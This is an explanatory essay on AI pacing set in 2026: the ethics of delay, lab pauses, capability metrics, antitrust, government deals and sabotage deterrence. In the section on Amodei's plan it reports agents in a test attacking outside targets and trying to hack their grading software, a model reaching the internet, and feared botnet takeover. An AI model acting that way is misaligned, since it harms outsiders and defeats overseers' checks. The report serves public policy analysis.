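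Governments can realistically work towards slowing AI down even if they can't achieve it soon. In 1982, Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that nuclear deterrence could "still be judged morally acceptable" as a step towards gradual disarmament, though not as an end in itself. A government could take a similar position on AI by staying competitive while it seriously tries to negotiate limits. The weakness is that the temporary step can last for decades. Pope Francis, who later condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons, evidently thought that the nuclear powers had stopped moving towards disarmament.

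### Delay costs lives

AI may help to discover drugs, diagnose diseases and make food and energy cheaper, so some people could die if slowing down delays those benefits. Leo told his audience that he had listened to scientists and engineers working on technologies "capable of alleviating immense suffering".

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, getting it six months later would cost 3 million lives. That is an enormous loss, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost about 8.2 billion. The delay would therefore save more lives than it cost, on average, if

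reduction in the chance of extinction > 3 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.04%

Someone who expects AI to cure ageing and nearly all disease could put the loss at 30 million lives, and the delay would then have to lower the risk of extinction by almost 0.4 percentage points to be justified. Suppose that risk is 1% and six months of extra safety work would remove a tenth of it. That 0.1-point reduction would justify the delay in the first case but not in the second. People who agree about the value of human life can therefore disagree about a delay because they expect different things from AI or from safety research. These figures count only people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations has more reason to avoid extinction.

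Invesco's *Are we slowing down AI progress?* argues that today's models would remain powerful tools even if development slowed, and falling prices would spread them further. Invesco is an investment firm that wants to reassure its clients, but the point is sound. A hospital that hasn't yet adopted last year's model can help more patients by adopting it, without waiting for next year's.

The objection is therefore stronger against what Leo wrote than against what the headlines reported, because AI saves lives when people use it, and he asks for slower adoption. He would have to reply that some uses do harm. At the launch he mentioned algorithms that can deny people healthcare or jobs on the basis of biased data. Testing such a system before using it may save more lives than are lost to the delay, while holding back one that already works well would lose more lives than it saves. By writing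 "at times", Leo leaves room for that distinction, but the phrase gives no way to make it.

### Who profits from restraint?

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, believes Amodei is sincerely worried about AI. But Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down would benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

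Karpf is particularly critical of the proposal to give independent evaluators desks inside the labs. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. An evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there, and one who earns as much will probably depend on funders who have also invested in the company. Karpf compares these evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop fraud at Enron, and wants the government to enforce the rules.

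Others think the rules themselves would keep out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to makers of new drugs designing an approval process that generic drug makers can't afford. Vice President JD Vance said companies "begging the government to regulate them" seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*.

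Chinese commentators see a national interest as well as a commercial one behind the call to slow down. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes Li Yong, a trade researcher, who calls the talk of slowing down a story that protects capital. In his view, it gives AI companies an excuse for huge investments that haven't put them far enough ahead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, says Americans expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. Amodei made the suspicion of a national interest more plausible by asking for a slowdown and tighter chip controls on China in the same essay.

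The critics disagree about the motive for requesting a slowdown. Karpf says Anthropic is winning the race, Li says American companies are worried that they aren't far enough ahead, and some critics in Huxiu's article think these companies want to change the rules because they have fallen behind. If a company can have selfish reasons to ask for a slowdown whether it is ahead, level or behind, its motive is of little help in judging whether a slowdown is a good idea.

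The appeals also have supporters who don't sell AI, including Leo and many of the signatories in 2023 and 2025. The idea also has costs for the industry. After Amodei's September essay, shares in SoftBank, which owns 13% of OpenAI, fell 10.7%, and Nvidia's fell 3% before the American market opened, according to Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI*. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they are no sign that investors expected to profit.

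A proposal can also benefit both a company and everyone else, as a common rule does in Gan's model. Self-interest matters much more for the details, because a company that is sincere about the danger may still prefer rules that it already meets and its competitors don't. The July letter is general enough to avoid most of these details. But according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said OpenAI helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter isn't purely a protest by staff against their employers.

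### Does the duty bind if others ignore it?

Philosophers have long disagreed about what people owe when others don't do their part. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that someone who keeps every promise when nobody else does only makes himself "a prey to others". He still thought people should want peace and be ready to keep their promises once it was safe. A government that takes this view can refuse to slow down alone but must still be willing to discuss an agreement.

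Liam Murphy argues in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that when people have a duty to help others, each owes only what would be a fair share if everyone took part, and doesn't have to make up for those who do nothing. Suppose a fair rule would require three labs to delay their next models by six months each. If two refuse, the third doesn't owe eighteen months, but their refusal doesn't automatically cancel its own six.

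Whether one competitor should delay when others don't depends partly on what its restraint would achieve. If a dam needs ten builders and only one turns up, that person has no duty to keep digging, because a tenth of a dam is useless. But a driver who passes a school should slow down even if other drivers don't, because each careful driver makes the children safer.

Labs should take some safety measures whatever their rivals do. A lab that knows its model could help people make biological weapons shouldn't release it just because a rival might release something similar. Giving up a lead so that governments have time to prepare depends more on rivals, since it may achieve little if they use up that time. Slowing research is somewhere in between, since in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of the safety improvement of a common rule.

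Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) shows what is wrong with ignoring small contributions. A hundred bandits each steal one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. They later feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit can say that he has harmed nobody, but all the villagers go hungry as before. Frontier AI labs have even less of an excuse, because there are few of them and each adds noticeably to the danger.

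John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people also have a duty to help bring about just arrangements that don't exist yet, if this doesn't require too great a sacrifice. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* ask the US government to do something similar. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI lab Thinking Machines, added that labs should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

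The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that Anthropic has listed some of the questions that would need to be settled, including what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A lab can work on those questions without giving up any of its lead. A lab that says it would slow down if others did, but does nothing to make that possible, has a much weaker excuse for racing.

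### How moral appeals change incentives

A moral appeal can make racing less profitable even if it doesn't persuade the people who run the labs. In the simple game with a 5% chance of catastrophe, a player gains 4.5 points by racing while its rival holds back. If public anger meant that any player who raced lost 5 points through fines, lost sales or lost staff, racing alone would leave a player 0.5 points worse off than holding back. Both would then prefer to hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. If the penalty were above 9.5 points, each would hold back whatever the other did.

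Law is the most reliable way to penalize companies that don't slow down, because it applies even to those that don't care about the moral appeal. Amodei says that only a law can ensure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But politicians need a reason to pass one. The Future of Life Institute found in a poll that the public generally agreed with its 2025 statement, but a poll by campaigners is weaker evidence than an independent one, and voters may care more about other issues.

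Staff can refuse to work for a reckless company, and the most valuable researchers are hard to replace. Customers are less dependable supporters of a slowdown. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the labs' pledges made more people aware of the risks but also worried some of the start-ups that buy their models. A start-up that plans its product around next year's model loses money if the model is late, but a hospital or bank that fears an accident might prefer a more cautious supplier.

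The campaign against nuclear testing shows what moral pressure can achieve. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test spread fallout over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in the baby teeth of American children. Testing had been a technical matter for governments, but parents began to object to it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961.

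In April 1963, Pope John XXIII called for an end to the arms race in his encyclical *Pacem in Terris*. Two months later, President Kennedy announced that the United States wouldn't test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't. In August, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and campaigner, had carried messages between Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and the Vatican. He then helped organise public support for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

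Moral pressure was only one cause of the treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments in 1962, and each had already learned a great deal from its tests. The treaty also left out underground testing, which caused much less fallout and was harder to detect from abroad. The United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. France and China didn't sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

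The treaty therefore ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, but not the arms race behind it. An appeal to slow AI could similarly lead companies to delay the public releases that worry people while they continue to train stronger models for their own use. Outsiders would find this training hard to detect, since training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as Anthropic wrote in June.

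## What has been done to slow down, and what could hold rivals to it?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their work to make it safer, and the heads of several rivals said they agreed with slowing down. But each lab has set its own limits and can drop them. No government or treaty has yet limited how fast companies may develop AI.

### Amodei's plan

When campaigners asked for a six-month pause in 2023, Dario Amodei thought it made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful AI from the weak models of the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI has been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer of 2026. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. They attacked targets unrelated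 to their task, sacrificed some of their own for the group and tried to hack the software grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and proposes three steps to gain that time:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees.
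2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI said it would follow. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators get desks, badges and company laptops. They can examine how a lab trains its models as well as test the finished ones, so they could tell rivals whether the lab was keeping a promise to slow down.

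Amodei compares AI labs' evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. But Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that those supervisors have influence because the government can punish the bank. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* adds that a bank doesn't employ its own examiners, while a lab invites and contracts its evaluators and keeps a narrow power to redact their findings. Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

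A separate review by the AI-testing non-profit METR suggests that outside reviewers with good access can still publish findings that embarrass the company they review. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the finding harder to check.

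### Why the plan includes chip controls

Amodei thinks American labs should slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, so anything that lengthens the lead also gives them more time for safety work. He therefore wants to stop sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, rented computing power, model theft and unauthorised distillation. He told ChinaTalk earlier that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead with AI and nothing would stop them.

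He also argues that widening the lead over the next three to five years could make it easier to negotiate limits later, but he thinks a dangerous swarm could exist much sooner, within a year.

The New Indian Express compares the plan to "subversion" in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the leader pauses and the laggard races. In that model, the laggard stops when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't make it more afraid. Widening the gap can even make restraint harder, because a laggard that is far behind needs a stronger reason to be cautious than one that is level with the leader.

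Shultz (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* that Amodei is inflaming tensions with China, the country whose cooperation the United States most needs. Both criticisms assume that China might agree to slow down. If it won't, chip controls still gain time, because a country with fewer chips takes longer to build a dangerous model.

### What the labs have done

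In its first pause, in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and software rewards good results. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI was responding to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

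In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was considering a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). No joint pause followed, but OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had released that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November.

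OpenAI also wants a "safety case" before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear companies use them too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls having one before continuing each run an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

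Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei recommends that a law require 60 to 90 days.

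Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what these measures would achieve, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff period | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
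| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

By the same model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods and existing models during the delay, so the run starts later but with better methods. A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model, but it still doesn't stop research, since a lab can use its previous model while it waits.

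These delays look even smaller given Anthropic's recent speed. A lab that develops AI twice as fast as a year ago would have to stop for half the year to average its old pace.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the only safe choice is to stop. Amodei rejects a full stop as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

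Elon Musk supports pacing but doubts that research will slow down. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect the public from a bad release but leave the labs' internal race much as it is.

### What could a limit measure?

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Labs could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

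perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and at 50% the perplexity is 2, so lower is better. The measure is attractive because it changes fairly smoothly as models improve, and a lab can calculate it before a model has learned to do any particular job.

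Perplexity scores from different labs aren't directly comparable, partly because labs divide text into tokens differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this one of perplexity's two main weaknesses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of 8^(1,000/800), or about 13.5. Labs could correct for this by measuring predictions per character.

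The other, more serious weakness is that perplexity misses what a model learns after pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although they came out almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. A limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, made a similar criticism on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, arguing that labs could easily game the measure and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. That exchange may be more useful than the measure itself, because rivals that show each other their progress have less reason to fear that one of them is secretly speeding up.

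*Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) describes three metrics Anthropic has proposed for tracking how fast AI is advancing. The first is how much of a lab's research is done by AI. Anthropic says Claude has led 26% of its AI research and development since August and helped with more than 90%. The second is how well the lab supervises its agents. Anthropic's monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, though a low rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitors missed things. The third is how much compute goes to safety, which at Anthropic was 6% of research compute in one week in July.

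Lifland would rather cap the compute that labs use for AI research. Evaluators could check such a cap more easily than they could judge whether a model is too capable, but it would give labs a strong reason to find methods that use less compute.

### Competition law

A lab that delays a model by six weeks on its own breaks no competition law, but two labs that agree to do so may break the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. The act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat a deal between rivals to produce less as illegal whatever its purpose. Companies can face criminal charges, and customers who sue and win can recover three times their losses.

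Two American antitrust cases show why the labs' lawyers might worry. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to slow the development of pollution controls, and they settled by promising not to do so. The case was about delaying a safety technology, so it is very different in spirit from slowing AI down, but it shows that antitrust law can apply to an agreement about the pace of research. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that they couldn't defend the ban on the grounds that competition itself was unsafe.

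*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that labs fear even cooperation on safety could attract the attention of competition authorities. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation they allow, and Amodei wants the government to help with the parts of his plan that are "legally challenging".

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The American Conservative warns of a cartel, arguing that new companies would struggle to afford to comply with rules that suit Anthropic. The danger is real, since companies allowed to discuss when to release models could easily end up discussing prices and customers too. Congress could reduce it by exempting only specific safety measures and having officials attend the talks.

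A law that sets the limit would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't making a deal with each other. American law lets rivals lobby together for such a limit. It also generally lets each company watch its competitors and respond independently, which is how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back.

### What governments have done

The New Indian Express reports that a proposed industry self-regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company telephoned President Trump. They objected that it would entrench the three leading labs. Within three days of Amodei's September essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Reuters reports that he has since said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind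 China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Chinese state media were hostile too. The Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude the country from global governance. The Chinese government may not share this view, and has shown more interest in safety talks than in a slowdown. It is also setting up its own global AI cooperation organisation, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

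On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for all AI. It commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that it sets no penalties, and it also doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. On 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Audits could make each lab safer, but in Gan's model the labs still have as much reason to race as before.

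When President Xi visited the United States in September, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack, though it wouldn't slow either country down. If both sides report incidents honestly, it could also bring their views of the danger closer together, which matters because the country less worried about the danger can force the other to race.

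The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, has wider support but commits its signatories to little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web points out that they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

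### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would go further. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), but only one would allow limits on speed:

| Proposal | What it would do about pace |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Lets the government block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
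| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and puts its own evaluators inside AI companies |

Government evaluators would address the main criticism of Amodei's version, because the lab wouldn't choose or pay them. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and Amodei fears a dangerous swarm could appear within 6 to 12 months.

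The law Amodei outlines in his November essay has five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, the 60-to-90-day wait and pacing the frontier. He also wants the government to be able to block releases or internal training that would put the public at unacceptable risk. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Lifland supports the power to block models but expects officials to face disputed judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure the risk reliably.

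Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks replies that the leading labs need nobody's permission to slow down and that the threat of lawsuits already makes them careful. A lab can pause alone, and lawsuits do give companies some reason to be careful. But courts act after the damage, and the agents in July attacked outsiders rather than OpenAI's customers, so the harm could have been serious without OpenAI losing a single customer.

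### Offering China a deal

An American law could bind American labs but not Chinese ones. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore want the United States to offer limits that apply to both countries, and to be ready to restrict trade to encourage China to accept.

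A threat like this works only if China expects to lose more by refusing than by accepting. The United States has leverage because Chinese labs still depend heavily on American chips, many of which are in other countries. But China also has to believe that the restrictions will end if it agrees. Amodei wants tight chip controls whether or not China agrees, which weakens the bargain because China couldn't earn relief from them. Washington's reversals on chip sales also make its promises harder to believe.

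China can answer by threatening to restrict its exports of rare earths. Each side could end up restricting trade without either slowing down.

The form of the limit matters as much as the threat. A freeze on progress in both countries would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, while a shared cap on capability would let China catch up. If the cap were set at the level of today's best American models, Chinese labs might reach it in roughly a year. The United States would then have to give up its lead in capability, though not its larger supply of chips, and American officials have so far shown no sign of accepting that.

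### Threatening sabotage

A government could also try to deter racing by threatening to disable a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's superintelligence lab, proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others with AI, its rivals would disable its project, so no country would have much to gain by trying.

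The threats would escalate in steps. A rival might begin by spying on the project, then secretly sabotage its training runs, then openly attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres with cyber weapons. As a last resort, it could bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build large data centres away from cities. They argue that countries could already carry out such attacks, so deterrence doesn't require the trust that a treaty does.

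Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that deterrence fails if governments can't see how far their rivals have got. A government may notice a rival's progress too late to strike, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and start a needless war. David Abecassis concludes in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need clearer, earlier warning signs, because self-improving AI might advance too quickly for them to react.

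Deterrence through sabotage is also less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait, but a country relying on sabotage has to strike first, on uncertain evidence. The damage may not last, because the target keeps its researchers and copies of its models. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that governments don't need perfect information to deter each other. That may be true of enormous projects, but those are also the easiest for inspectors to find, so a country that knows enough to threaten them could use the same information to check a treaty.

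### Counting and inspecting compute

An agreement on compute could start with the chips. Few companies can make them, so the two governments could record each new chip at the factory and track where it goes. Existing chips would be harder to track. Smuggled ones could be missing from any list, and even by Epoch AI's lowest estimate, enough of them have reached China for a frontier training run if someone could gather them in one place.

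A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would be hard to hide. The chips alone need at least 100 megawatts, and satellites can see the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips might use about as much electricity as a large office building. A country could therefore hide many small sites more easily than one large one, though training a single model across them would be slower.

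An outside observer who found a data centre couldn't tell whether its machines were building a new model or helping people with recipes, the New Indian Express notes. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the lab would give inspectors a record of the training run. The inspectors could then repeat small parts of the run and see whether the results matched the snapshots.

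They wouldn't have to check every chip. If they chose chips at random, then

chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of chips breaking the rule)^(chips inspected)

If 1% of the chips were being used to break the rule, checking 300 would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time. But inspectors who chose from a list of 100,000 declared chips would never catch a project that ran entirely on undeclared ones.

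Reinforcement learning makes inspections harder, because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when serving customers. Inspectors would also see valuable secrets, so an American lab might refuse to show Chinese inspectors its training records, and a Chinese lab would have the same concern about Americans. Engineers could try to build equipment that confirms compliance without revealing the model, but both governments would have to trust it.

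A fixed limit on compute would also get weaker every year. If researchers cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, matching a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. A project that small might fit in an inconspicuous building.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, SALT I, had a similar weakness. Amodei suggests SALT as a model for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of long-range missile launchers they each had, which the other could count by satellite. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers from them. But the agreement didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites couldn't count, and both countries kept adding warheads.

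Chips resemble the launchers, and better algorithms resemble the extra warheads. Limiting chips would still help by removing the easiest way to go faster, but labs would work harder to get more out of each chip. Later arms treaties dealt with warheads by letting inspectors visit missile bases. An AI agreement would probably need inspectors from the start, because algorithms improve quickly and photographs can't show how fast AI is improving itself.

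SALT I is a more encouraging example of rivals accepting second place. It let the Soviet Union keep more land-based launchers than the United States, about 1,600 to 1,054, while the United States had more warheads. Each government could accept being behind on one measure because it was ahead on another. China might similarly accept having fewer chips if it kept its advantages in electricity and manufacturing, though this would be harder if the US and Chinese governments both believed that whoever had the best AI would lead in everything else.

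### Doubts about an agreement

Before Xi's visit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised against ruling the two leaders out. The summit produced the hotline, a real but small result. Sceptics can point out that it slowed neither government down.

The most ambitious proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China pause frontier research for a couple of years and check each other for cheating. Semafor thinks it reads a bit like a fairy tale, because it depends on leaders setting aside politics and personal interest. Lifland, who supports the plan, argues that an agreement with China is probably necessary however difficult it is, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows.

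Lifland would have the United States pause first, to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China still insisted on racing, American labs would resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race. China might use the pause to catch up and then refuse to sign a treaty. A short pause would limit how much China could catch up, but it might not leave enough time to negotiate the treaty.

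Other countries have reasons to object even if Washington and Beijing agree. The Toda Peace Institute wants the United Nations to lead work on verification, with a central role for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. The New Indian Express points out that every measure for slowing China would also slow a country like India, which is trying to catch up with both China and the United States. A treaty between those two could look like a way for them to stay ahead of everyone else.

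Some narrower agreements would avoid many of these problems. Amodei suggests starting with a ban on AI help for biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Outsiders could check part of this by asking public models for dangerous information, without counting chips or seeing how a lab trains its models. They couldn't check the models that labs and armies keep for themselves, which a government that meant to cheat would use.
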